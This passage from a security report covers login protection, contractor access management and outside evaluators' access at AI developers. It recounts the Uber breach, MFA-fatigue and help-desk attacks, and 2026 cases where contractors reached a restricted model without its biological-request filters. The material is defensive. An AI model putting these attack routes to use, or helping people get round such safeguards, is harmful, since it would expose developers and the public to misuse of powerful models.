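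The paper's other headline figure, that more than 99.99% of accounts with a second factor stayed secure, is less informative because almost 99% of the accounts without one did too. Even the 99.22% figure probably overstates the second factor's effect, because organisations that switch it on are likely to be more careful in other ways, and the study could not separate the two effects.

Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with a second factor that attackers had tried to enter using the correct, leaked password. The second factor failed in 1.66% of cases with text messages, 0.99% with app codes and 0.97% with push notifications, and in 1.44% overall. If the passwords of all 346 people at the invented developer leaked and attackers tried each one, a failure rate of 1.44% would let them into about five accounts. Attackers who were targeting the developer specifically would probably get into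 more.

The study gives no failure rate for hardware keys, so the case for them rests mostly on how they work, backed by a few real attacks that they withstood. It is still a good case, because relaying the key's answer fails regardless of how alert the user is or how persistent the attacker is.

### NIST's levels, and which asset needs which

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) divide logins into three authentication assurance levels. The requirements in the table come from the guidelines' chapter *Authentication Assurance Levels*. The last column is a suggestion for AI developers.

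| Level | What the user must prove | Resistance to phishing | New login due after | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One factor | Not required | 30 days | None of the assets in this field |
| 2 | Two different factors | The site must offer a resistant option | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle | Office tools, staff directory, labelling pages |
| 3 | Two factors, including a private key that nobody can export from its hardware | Required | 12 hours, or 15 minutes idle | Weights, cluster and network administration, unreleased models without safeguards |

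Only the 12-hour limit is mandatory; the other times are recommendations. Level 3 rules out passkeys that a cloud account copies between devices, because copying requires a private key that can leave the hardware. Someone who took over the cloud account might also get the passkey. NIST also says checks on a user's location or network address do not count as a factor, and a fingerprint counts only together with a physical device. US federal agencies must require phishing-resistant login from their staff, contractors and partners, even at level 2.

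An AI developer should copy that last rule. Level 2 allows a password and a text message, which is too weak for anything that leads to research code or to conversations about research methods. Level 2 with a compulsory passkey or security key is reasonable for those systems, but repositories whose code runs in training jobs should require level 3. Security keys are cheap compared with the assets they protect. At an assumed $50 each, two keys for each of the 346 people would cost about $35,000. Doing the same for a labelling workforce of 50,000 would cost $5 million, so passkeys on workers' own devices make more sense for those who only open a web page.

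Anthropic and OpenAI already use hardware keys. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that employees logged in with them, and that anyone who needed access to model weights had to authenticate with a physical key at the time of the request, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expired automatically. The company required "multi-factor authentication" from outside partners that host its models but did not specify hardware keys, so its published rule would allow partners to use a weaker factor than Anthropic itself uses. In 2026, OpenAI began requiring hardware keys for outside users of its cyber programme.

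### The Uber breach of 2022

In September 2022 an intruder got into Uber's internal systems through a contractor's account. The account's second factor blocked several login attempts before it failed.

Uber's *Security update* (2022) reports that malware had infected an Uber contractor's personal device and exposed the contractor's Uber password, which the attacker probably bought on a criminal market. The attacker tried to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor didn't approve the requests at first, but eventually accepted one.

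According to the attacker's account in InfoQ's *Multi-Factor Authentication Fatigue Key Factor in Uber Breach* (2022), the contractor accepted a login request because the attacker, posing as Uber IT staff on WhatsApp, said the requests would stop only if the contractor accepted one.

According to Uber, the attacker then accessed several other employees' accounts and through them gained higher permissions on a number of internal tools. Uber did not mention the VPN or a stored administrator credential in its statement. Dark Reading reported that the stolen credentials were for the VPN. CyberArk's *Unpacking the Uber Breach* (2022) reconstructs the next steps from public reports. The contractor's account probably had no special permissions, but it could open a shared network folder that far too many people could read. The folder held a script containing an administrator's credential for Uber's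 password vault, the system that stores the most powerful logins. Uber apparently had not changed the credential for some time.

The story of the script is less certain than the beginning of the account. Sophos noted that it came from the intruders, in a Telegram conversation, and not from Uber. CyberArk sells password vaults, though not the one in this case, so it has an interest in directing attention to stored credentials. The Cyber Safety Review Board repeated the story but cited CyberArk for it.

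The attacker gained access to Uber's Slack messages, an internal finance tool and reports of security flaws. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems that run its apps or changed any code.

| Step | Would number matching have helped? | Would a security key have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Malware takes the password | No | No, unless the key had replaced the password |
| The attacker sends request after request | Yes, a worn-down user has no number to enter | Yes, there is no request to accept |
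| "Uber IT" asks the contractor to approve | Perhaps not, because the attacker can supply the number | Yes, the contractor has nothing to approve or pass on |
| The attacker searches the network from a VPN session | No | No |
| The attacker uses the credential from the script | No | Only if the vault had demanded a key as well |

A key would very probably have stopped this attacker at the login page. But anyone who got in by another route, including a contractor with a legitimate login, could have opened the folder and found the script. A segmented network would have made the folder harder to reach, and a vault that accepted administrators only from a few listed machines would have made the credential less useful.

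Requiring a security key at the vault is difficult because some scripts run unattended, with nobody there to touch the key. People therefore write the password into the script and exempt its account from the requirement. According to InfoQ, the vault also held the credentials for Duo, Uber's second-factor product. An intruder with enough control over a second-factor system can register a new device or turn off the check for chosen accounts, so the system's administrators need at least as much protection as the weights.

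### Ways round the factor

The easiest way past a security key may be to call the help desk and say the key is lost. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers collected facts about employees beforehand, including the answers to their security questions, and then talked support staff into resetting their logins. Such facts are poor proof of identity. Doerfler and colleagues found that asking for the account's registered phone number stopped only 26% of phishers. The help desk should require the caller's other registered key. If there isn't one, someone who knows the employee should confirm the request, preferably in person because voice and video can be faked. The developer should accept the resulting delay for any account that can read model weights.

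People lose security keys, and more often they leave them at home. The same study found that Google users with two-factor login passed 67% of security-key challenges and 82% of text-message challenges. Nearly everyone who tried to answer with a key succeeded. The others skipped the challenge or gave up, in many cases presumably because they didn't have the key with them. The remedy is to issue two keys on the first day, one to carry and one to leave in a safe place. A person who has lost both can get a one-day login that opens email and the calendar but nothing near the cluster.

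If the system falls back on a text message, the account is only as secure as that message. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) therefore examines the recovery methods users set up alongside their login methods. It also describes an analysis of usability flaws in account recovery at 78 popular websites, so large services have difficulty with recovery too.

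Registering a new factor can open a similar gap. Some of the intruders the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated added their own devices to the accounts they had entered, which let them pass the second-factor check when they returned. Registering a new key should require an existing one, and the system should notify the account's owner of the registration through a separate channel.

Attackers can avoid the login altogether by stealing a session token, a long random string that the site gives the browser after a successful login. The browser sends the token with every request so that the user need not log in again. Malware that copies the token gives the thief a session that has already passed every check. Sophos describes criminals who collect session cookies, which hold these tokens, along with passwords and sell them together. Some fake login pages also collect tokens. A security key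 prevents this because a login through the fake page never completes, but it does not stop malware on the contractor's laptop from copying a token.

Shorter sessions help only a little. A token stolen at a random moment in a 12-hour session has six hours left on average, and a fast connection can transfer a terabyte in 13 minutes. Requiring the key again for sensitive actions, as Anthropic does for access to weights, is more effective. The developer can also tie each session to a secret in the laptop's hardware, so that a copied token fails on another machine. Malware on the contractor's own laptop can still act while the session is open, and the device check is the defence against that.

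Organisations also exempt some accounts from the second factor. Typical examples are an account belonging to an executive who complained, an account used by an old program that can't display a login page, a test account, and an account that several contractors share. An intruder with a list of stolen passwords can find the exempted accounts by trying every password on it. A second factor also doesn't prevent bribery, because it doesn't require a second person. Lapsus$ paid some employees and contractors to approve login requests, and a bribed employee can touch a security key just as easily.

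API keys and service accounts, the logins that programs use, usually have no second factor, so anyone who has the string can use it. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that intruders found access keys for Amazon's cloud in Slack messages and administrator passwords in a spreadsheet. Since a program can't touch a security key, the developer has to limit the credential in other ways. The best replacement is a token that the cloud system issues to a running job and that expires within about an hour. If a program needs a lasting key, the key should work only from listed machines and for one task, and the developer should change it on a schedule. Software that searches code, chat and shared folders for credentials will find many that people have left there.

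SSH needs a separate check because engineers often log in to a cluster with a private key stored as an ordinary file on their laptop, and the relay host may accept it without using the central login service. In that case, anyone who copies the file can log in to the cluster, even if the developer has issued everyone with security keys. The relay host should accept only SSH keys held in hardware, or short-lived certificates that users obtain by logging in centrally.

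### Rolling out keys and counting exceptions

A developer that can't change everyone's login at once should start with the accounts that can remove the protection from all the others. The invented developer might use the following order.

1. The 15 people who administer the login service, the network and the cluster, or who reset logins at the help desk.
2. The 25 staff who can read model weights.
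3. The 46 outsiders. The developer knows less about their devices and has more trouble recognising them on the phone.
4. The other 260 staff.

Work on service accounts and API keys should start alongside the first group, because it takes longest and doesn't depend on handing out hardware. Two emergency accounts with keys in a safe let the administrators back in if the login service fails.

Each group goes through two stages. In the first, people register their keys and use them while the old methods still work. In the second, the developer switches the old methods off. Only the second stage keeps attackers out, because they will use the weakest method available. Stopping after the first stage is tempting because a chart of registered keys already looks good and the complaints begin with the second.

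The measure of progress should therefore be the number of accounts that can log in only with a key. If 340 of the 346 people (98%) have registered a key, but 58 of those 340 can still choose an app code instead, the login rules protect only 282 accounts (82%). The other 64 are exceptions, and each needs a named owner, a reason, an expiry date and a note of what the account can reach. No exceptions should be allowed for accounts with access to weights.

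A count of second-factor exceptions doesn't show how long each one lasts, so it helps to add up the days as well. Ten people who each wait three days for a replacement key add 30 exception-days in a year, while one test account forgotten all year adds 365. In 2025 Anthropic planned better metrics for how promptly it resolved exceptions.

The list of exceptions will be incomplete, because it contains only those that somebody recorded. To check it, the developer uses the login records of the VPN, the relay host, the cloud console and every other entrance to count all successful logins without a key over the past 30 days, and compares them with the list. Any login the list doesn't cover came through a route nobody knew about.

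Credentials used by programs should be counted separately from people's, since including several hundred of them in the percentage for people would make both figures hard to interpret. The useful numbers are the total and how many never expire, work from any network, or can reach weights, code or the login service. The first such count would reveal a credential like the one in Uber's script, which never changed and gave access to the password vault.

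## Setting up, supervising and ending a contractor's access

A security key keeps strangers out of a contractor's account, but it still lets in a contractor whose job ended last week if nobody has closed the account. Somebody has to decide who gets an account, what it can access and when it closes. The developer depends on the vendor to report which contractors have joined, moved or left.

Outside firms are involved in a growing share of breaches. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) puts the share at 48%, and Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives 30% for the previous year and 15% for the year before that. These figures cover software suppliers as well as service providers, so the share of breaches that began with a contractor's account is probably much smaller.

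Verizon also measured how quickly such firms repair their own cloud accounts. Only 23% of them fully fixed missing or badly secured second factors. Weak passwords and wrongly set permissions lasted longer, and the firms took almost eight months to clear half of them. A developer that finds such a fault at a vendor should withhold access until the vendor has fixed it, because the fix may take most of a year.

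### The procedure

The table sets out the procedure in order. The sponsor is the employee who needs the work done.

| Step | Who is responsible | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the task | Sponsor | Nobody can say what an account is for |
| 2. Choose the least access that serves it | Sponsor proposes, the system's owner decides | The account holds permissions it has never used |
| 3. Vet the firm and the person | Security team vets the firm; the vendor or the developer screens the person | The vendor has no screening record for somebody with a login |
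| 4. Write the contract terms | Lawyers, with the security team | The vendor reports a departure late and nothing happens |
| 5. Issue a named account and a managed device | Account administrators | One account logs in from two cities on the same morning |
| 6. Set an expiry date | Account administrators | An account has no end date, or one later than the contract's |
| 7. Supervise | Sponsor watches the work, security team the logs | An alert reaches nobody who knows what the contractor should be doing |
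| 8. Renew or remove | Sponsor renews; otherwise the system removes | Somebody logs in after their last working day |

Most of these steps have a counterpart in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces the relevant chapters in *Personnel Security (PS)* and *Access Control (AC)*. The catalogue leaves nearly all the time limits blank, so an organisation can formally comply with every control and still take a month to close an account.

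### Before the account exists

The system's owner uses the sponsor's description of the task to decide what access to grant and when to end it. "Measure the model's response time on the test cluster until 31 January" is specific enough for both decisions, whereas "Support the inference team" could justify almost any permission and gives no end date.

When a task is narrow, the system's owner can look for the least access the contractor needs to do it. An employee may be able to run the sensitive step and hand over the result. If the contractor will need results every day, a small service can return them, as with the engineer who needed timings. For some work, the contractor can use a copy of the code or data with the sensitive parts removed. Direct access is for tasks that none of these arrangements can handle.

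Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to the code may reveal restricted material to people not authorized to read it. If a contractor gets an internal assistant of this kind, it should search only the files that the contractor could open directly.

Vetting covers both the firm and the person. The developer can vet the firm through a questionnaire, an outside auditor's certificate or a test by its own staff. A questionnaire is enough for a vendor whose workers open one web page, but not for one whose engineers log in to the cluster. For people, SP 800-53 calls for the organisation to assign a risk level to each position, screen whoever fills it before granting access, and screen them again under conditions set in advance. The developer can let the vendor screen labellers and inspect a sample of the records, but it should itself screen anyone who could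 gain access to the weights. It should also check identity when it hands over the security key, to confirm that the person receiving it is the one who was screened.

The contract should contain at least these terms:

- The vendor tells a named person at the developer about every departure or transfer within a fixed time. SP 800-53 requires such a notice. A FedRAMP baseline that Cloudaware's *PS-7 External Personnel Security (L)(M)(H)* reproduces sets the limit at 24 hours, although FedRAMP's own 2026 text leaves it open. One American university, in TAMU-CC's *PS-7 Third-party Personnel Security*, has the notice go to the contract's owner, who is more likely than a shared mailbox to act on it.
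- The vendor may use subcontractors only with written consent, and the same terms bind them.
- Each worker signs an access agreement before the first login and signs again when the terms change.
- Nobody lends or shares an account.
- The vendor reports a suspected breach within a set number of hours.
- At the end, the vendor returns or destroys the developer's data and confirms this in writing.
- The developer may inspect the vendor's compliance and may suspend anyone's access at once, without owing damages for the lost work.

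Without the right to suspend, a manager who sees something odd has to weigh a suspicion against a bill for 40 idle people. A vendor that breaks the notice clause may owe a penalty, but the former worker's account still stays open.

### Running the account

Every contractor needs a personal account. SP 800-53 permits shared accounts only under conditions the organisation has defined, and requires a process for changing their passwords whenever somebody leaves the group. If the invented developer's 40 contractors shared one login and 10 of them left each quarter, the administrators would have to change the password about every nine days. They also couldn't tell from the logs which contractor had done what.

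Workers often start sharing accounts because the developer is slow to issue new ones. A replacement worker who has to wait a week for an account will be tempted to use a colleague's or the departed worker's. Issuing accounts within a day removes this reason for sharing.

Contractors can work on three kinds of device. A laptop that the developer owns and manages gives the most control, and Anthropic and others already manage their employees' machines this way. A vendor-managed laptop can meet the same requirements, but the developer needs a way to check that it does. The contractor's own machine is acceptable for a labelling page, but for anything more it should only display a remote desktop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out personal devices for AI research from their insight level 3 upwards.

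The administrators should set the expiry date when they create the account, at 30 days or the end of the contract, whichever comes first. NIST's commentary, reprinted in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, explains that temporary accounts should close automatically after a set period rather than at the administrator's convenience. A 30-day limit generates about 490 renewals a year for the 40 contractors. A 7-day limit would generate nearly 2,100, and sponsors would soon be approving them without reading them. The account should therefore keep its 30-day limit, but its most sensitive permissions should expire within hours.

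Supervision needs both the security team and the contractor's sponsor. The security team can see that an account ran a job at 3 a.m. or opened an unfamiliar folder, but only the sponsor knows whether the timing work called for it. An alert about a contractor should therefore go to both, and the security team should be able to suspend the account without waiting for the sponsor to respond. SP 800-53 also provides for disabling an account within a set time once the organisation discovers that the account holder poses a significant risk.

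A contractor's permissions accumulate from project to project, just as firewall rules do. At each renewal, the sponsor should review which permissions the account has used since the previous renewal and remove the rest.

### Closing the account

Disabling a contractor's login may leave other ways in. Administrators also have to end open sessions and revoke access tokens, SSH certificates and any API keys the contractor created. They have to change any shared password the contractor knew. Jobs the contractor started may still be running under their own identities, and somebody has to stop them or take them over. SP 800-53 also calls for the organisation to hold an exit interview on security, recover its equipment, and keep its access to files the departing person controlled.

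The baseline in Cloudaware's *PS-4 Personnel Termination (L)(M)(H)* allows four hours to disable access, but a hostile dismissal calls for faster action. Open Security Architecture reproduces NIST's advice to consider disabling the account before telling the person about the dismissal. When the person works for a vendor, the vendor has to tell the developer before it tells the worker, and it will do so only if both sides agreed on this beforehand.

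Automation matters most when ending access. According to NIST's commentary in grokify's *PS*, the people in a large organisation who need to know about a departure may hear late or not at all. In *Identity and Access Management* (2026), FedRAMP now expects cloud providers to automate the management of every account, from creation to removal.

### A vendor that reports departures a week late

Suppose the invented developer's vendor replaces 10 of its 40 workers in a quarter and reports each departure seven days late. If the developer closes each account the day it hears, each stays open for seven days after its owner leaves, for a total of 10 × 7 = 70 account-days. If none of these periods overlap, a former worker's account still works on roughly four out of every five days in a 90-day quarter.

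A 30-day expiry helps only a little. If departures fall at random within the 30 days, 7 accounts in 30 expire during the week's delay, on average halfway through it. That saves 7/30 × 3.5, or about 0.8 days per departure, and reduces the total from 70 days to about 62. The saving disappears if the sponsor, who hasn't heard about the departure either, renews the account. Renewal should therefore require the vendor to confirm that the person still works on the contract.

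Expiry is far more useful when the vendor forgets to report somebody altogether. Without it, the account stays open until the next review. The baseline in Cloudaware's *AC-2 Account Management (L)(M)(H)* requires quarterly reviews for privileged accounts and yearly reviews for the rest. A forgotten account stays open for about 182 days on average with a yearly review, compared with an average of 15 days and a maximum of 30 with a 30-day expiry.

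A daily staff list shortens the delay in closing accounts. Each morning the vendor's system sends the names of everyone assigned to the contract, and the developer's system disables any account whose owner is not on the list. No account then stays open for more than a day after its owner leaves the contract, so the total is at most 10 account-days.

| Arrangement | All 10 departures reported | One of the 10 never reported |
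|---|---|---|
| Notice a week late, yearly review | 70 account-days | About 245 |
| Notice within 24 hours, account disabled within 4 more, yearly review | Up to 12 | Up to 11, plus about 182 for the forgotten account |
| Notice a week late, 30-day expiry | About 62 | About 71 |
| Daily staff list | Up to 10 | Up to 10 |

The last row assumes that the list comes straight from the vendor's staffing records. If the manager who reports departures a week late also types the list, it will be a week out of date. A payroll list would also be inaccurate, because it would include workers the vendor has moved to other clients. On some days, the list won't arrive. Disabling all 40 accounts immediately would stop the work, but leaving them all active would let the vendor bypass the control by not sending the list. The developer could allow one missed day for labelling-page accounts and none for accounts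 that reach the cluster.

The two measures work best together, since expiry closes whatever the list misses. What an account can reach still matters more than how many days it stays open, because a day is enough time for an angry former worker to copy any weights the account can reach.

### Labellers, engineers and hosting staff

Labelling firms have too many workers for any sponsor to know them all. With the same turnover and delay, a workforce of 50,000 would leave former workers' accounts open for a total of 87,500 account-days in a quarter, or about 970 accounts on any given day. The developer therefore has to connect its account system to the vendor's staffing system and limit each account to one web page with a few tasks on it.

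*Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, by CIS, a non-profit that publishes security standards, recommends removing inactive accounts as one defence against breaches through vendors. The rule is easy to apply and removes many old accounts. But if an intruder is using a former worker's account, the account stays active and the rule misses it, even though it is the one that most needs closing.

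Labelling firms may also pass work on to other firms. The workers are then employed by a company that the developer has no contract with, possibly in another country, and the developer has not seen how they were screened. The staff list should name each worker's actual employer, and the developer should refuse a second layer of subcontracting unless there is a strong reason to allow it. Logins from a country where the vendor has no office are a sign that somebody has passed the work on without asking.

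Contracted engineers are few and stay longer, and because they work like employees, they often end up with too much access. For example, a colleague might add an engineer to the team's mailing group, which also gives access to the team's code repository. Marking contractor accounts in the directory and barring them from employee groups prevents this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, from insight level 2, each body of sensitive research have a list of who may see it and, from level 3, a separate confidentiality agreement. An engineer's departure takes the longest to process because engineers leave behind scripts, keys and scheduled jobs.

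Hosting partners' staff may have no account in the developer's directory that the developer could disable, so it has to rely on the partner's controls and on evidence that they work. In 2025, Anthropic required partners that host its models to match its own controls, including role-based access, code review by more than one person, protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration testing and approval of access to deployed models. The developer can reduce its dependence by keeping the decryption keys itself. That protects the stored weights, but not the copy in use on the partner's processors, unless the hardware isolates that copy from the machine's administrators. When a technician leaves the hosting company, the developer will learn of it only if the contract requires the partner to report it, and can confirm that the technician's access has ended only by seeing the partner's logs.

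### The RUSI framework for outside evaluators

Evaluators need a different approach because their job is to find what the developer has missed. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out to describe the risks of each kind of access evaluators might have. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the framework in May 2026. It is based on three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and on individual consultations. These involved 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of leading AI developers. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts.

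The framework borrows three access levels from Jacob Charnock and colleagues' *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

| Level | What the evaluator can do or see | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read answers, with basic documentation | Basic outside checks and a search for weaknesses |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind each word, change how the model picks words, train it further on the evaluator's own data, and read fuller documentation | Better tests of what the model can do when pushed |
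| AL3, white-box | See everything inside the model, including weights and training data, with full development records | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as the current state of the art for external evaluators, but they found no developer that had disclosed more training data than AL1 requires.

Hurel and colleagues then rate kinds of access against kinds of harm in an access-risk matrix. The harms include theft of the model, tampering with it and accidental exposure. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without this access, "medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. Two of the harms concern accounts: credential compromise, in which an attacker obtains the evaluator's login, and access persistence, in which somebody exploits access that continues after its authorization ends.

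| What the evaluator can reach | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, reading | Medium | Not rated |
| Model internals, changing | Medium | High |
| System settings | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Medium | Not rated |
| Evaluation data and results | Medium | Not rated |
| Connected tools and test environment | Not rated | High |
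| Computing infrastructure | High | High |

Only computing infrastructure rates high on both measures. Its credentials are valuable targets, and access to it is the hardest to detect and revoke. Evaluators seldom need this access, because the developer's staff can operate the machines that run their jobs.

The gaps in the grid deserve some suspicion, because an unrated combination may be one that the experts did not get to. An evaluator who still has permission to read weights after a project ends could copy them months later, but the grid has no rating for that combination. It also has no rating for credential compromise through connected tools, although another table in the same paper links those tools, and the login tokens they use, to that risk.

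To prevent credential compromise, Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for multifactor login, hardware keys and least privilege. Developer and evaluator share responsibility for training staff, monitoring for unusual activity, agreeing a contractual duty to report breaches and assessing the evaluator's security before access begins. To prevent access from lasting longer than it should, they have the developer set credentials to expire. Both sides regularly check who still has access, look for dormant accounts, put an end date in the contract and work through a checklist when access ends. These are much the same measures as for any contractor. Hurel and colleagues don't specify how long any of them should take.

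The framework covers evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models. It leaves out government regulators, and it was not designed for labellers, contracted engineers or hosting staff. Its ratings are based on published research, reported incidents and the experts' judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Few of the incidents involve an evaluator. Their example of access persistence is a contractor's folder that anyone could open, which is a different fault from an account that stayed active after it was no longer needed. Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access evaluators get. Hurel and colleagues state that the paper's views are not necessarily Google's, and its recommendations don't obviously favour developers. The ratings give developers a reasonable starting list of things to check, but they are not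 measurements of risk.

### How deep an evaluator's access should go

The first argument for deep access is that testing from outside is weak. An evaluator who can only send prompts can try a limited number, and chooses them based on what they thought to look for. Hurel and colleagues cite an argument by Stephen Casper and others that explanations based on outputs alone may misidentify what caused an answer. A model that refuses a dangerous request may be unable to fulfil it, or able but trained to refuse. Training the model further on the evaluator's own data can help show which is true, but requires AL2. In 2025 the British government reported that evaluators struggled to get the information they needed, partly because developers feared for their commercial secrets. RUSI opens the summary of its recommendations by warning against letting security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation.

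Developers have good reasons for caution, though. Testing a model for dangers isn't worthwhile if the test lets the people it was meant to guard against steal the model. Each level of access adds something to steal, and AL3 in its plainest form gives the weights to an outside evaluator, which usually has far fewer people than the developer to defend them. Even at AL1, someone who steals the login can question the model systematically and train an imitation on its answers.

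An evaluator can have access to weights without possessing them, and much of this conflict comes from treating the two as the same. The weights can stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluator's programs can run there too, in an environment from which the evaluator cannot copy files. The evaluator can then measure what happens inside the model and take away the measurements once somebody has checked that they contain nothing else. Further training can work similarly. The evaluator supplies the data, and the developer trains a separate copy and deletes it after the tests. Hurel and colleagues list several things this arrangement needs, including isolated hardware for access to weights and sealed environments for further training.

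Not everyone on the evaluator's team needs the same level of access. If all six of the invented developer's evaluators had white-box access for 28 days, the total would be 168 person-days. If only the two making internal measurements had it, and the other four just sent prompts, the total would be 56.

A developer gives up less by extending an outside evaluator's access than by deepening it. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum of 20 business days, and they found no leading developer that had allowed more. Twenty business days are 28 calendar days, which fits within a 30-day expiry. Longer evaluations are possible if access is renewed. One three times as long would need two renewals, and each would be a chance to remove permissions that the team no longer uses.

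Evaluators who work inside the developer's environment lose some of their independence. The developer could read the tests as they run and fix the model's responses to those specific prompts instead of the underlying fault. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which makes it easier for the developer to see the tests. As a compromise, the security team could see who connected, when, and how much data moved, while the prompts stay encrypted unless an alert gives a reason to open them. The evaluator would hold one of the two keys needed to decrypt them, with an agreed exception for emergencies. The evaluator also has to know that the model under test is the one the developer will release. A fingerprint of the weights file, calculated in the evaluator's presence and again at release, would show whether they are the same.

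## How contractor access failed in 2026

Anthropic had two serious failures of contractor access in 2026. In one, people outside the organisations it had approved used its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the other, about 50,000 contracted workers used its models for eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Two other cases, one involving a testing firm and one a Pentagon network, are less well established.

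### The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was so good at hacking. In testing, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers and had written working attacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access for defensive work to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

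Bloomberg relied on documents it had viewed and on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it doesn't show how the group got in.

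The group needed the model's web address and an account or key that its server would accept. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the address from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group knew about Anthropic's practices from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI models. A second-hand account, devtake's *A Discord group guessed Anthropic's URL pattern and walked into Claude Mythos*, adds that the hackers had reached Mercor through litellm, an open-source program for connecting software to AI models. The Next Web attributes the guess to the group's familiarity with Anthropic's addresses and does not mention Mercor.

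The accounts also differ on how the group obtained its login. *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, a page on a security company's site, describes shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorized contractors. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026) refers to compromised credentials, which suggests theft. Better login protection might have helped if an outsider stole the credentials, but a contractor who willingly shares access can get around most of it, so the developer then has to notice the unusual use.

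Anthropic itself confirmed very little in April.

| Claim | Who stood behind it in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outsiders got in through a vendor's environment | Anthropic said it was investigating a report of this |
| The access went no further than that environment | Anthropic had seen no evidence that it did, but was still investigating |
| The group had used the model since 7 April | Bloomberg's unnamed source |
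| One member worked for a contractor | Bloomberg, as relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez and The Next Web |
| The group used contractors' shared accounts and keys | The *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security* page; PointGuard AI describes compromised credentials |
| Data from the Mercor breach helped the group guess the address | Bloomberg, as relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| The group was curious and meant no harm | Bloomberg's source |

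The main failure was probably in authorization, although Anthropic had not confirmed the access route. The server should have refused any account that Anthropic had not approved for Mythos Preview, even if its user knew the address. The guessable address was a smaller fault. Anthropic could have switched to random addresses after the Mercor breach, but anyone given the new address could still have passed it on.

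David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. The arithmetic supports him. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it on, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, since a random online forum had. That doesn't follow, because the forum reportedly had a contractor's help. His estimate leaves out workers at labelling vendors, who could apparently reach the model without being on the list of partners.

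### The API key in Anthropic's risk report

In August, Anthropic disclosed an incident that looks much the same in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers events up to 15 July. According to The Next Web, an outsider alerted Anthropic in April. The company found that a small number of the vendors' labelling staff had exploited a flaw to get an API key that gave them access to models they did not need for their work. The commentary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* places the flaw in a data collection platform.

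The route stayed open for several weeks, and for roughly two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. He agrees that the contractors were unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, but worries more about distillation, or training another model on Mythos Preview's answers.

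The Next Web and the commentary both describe this incident without connecting it to Bloomberg's story, so the connection is an inference, but the evidence for it is fairly strong. The incident and Bloomberg's story both involve Mythos Preview, contractors and a vendor's systems, and both date from April. The 14 days between the announcement and Bloomberg's article match the "roughly two weeks" in the risk report. The outside tip may have been Bloomberg's request for comment, though no source says so.

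Bloomberg's and Anthropic's accounts differ in some details. Bloomberg describes a forum with one contractor in it, whereas Anthropic describes several contractors at more than one vendor. Anthropic attributes the access to a flaw in a platform and Bloomberg to a guessed address, but a group could have needed both. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez repeated Bloomberg's report that the group still had access, although Anthropic had been investigating since at least 21 April and says it closed the route on the day it learned of it. Either that detail was already out of date or there were two incidents. A single incident is more likely, because two incidents would mean that two sets of people reached the same restricted model through vendors in the same month.

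Contractors could reach Mythos Preview for two weeks, mostly before anyone at Anthropic knew. The company learned of the access from an outsider and responded in 90 minutes. Each key should have listed the models its holder was assigned, and the server should have refused all others. Failing that, a daily check of the models each vendor account used against those it was assigned could have cut the exposure to about a day.

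Several of the usual contractor controls would have done little. The Next Web describes the contractor in Bloomberg's story as currently employed, so neither prompt notice of departures nor a daily staff list would have closed the account. A 30-day expiry would probably have come too late. A security key would not have stopped a program that held a valid API key.

### Eleven months without biological filters

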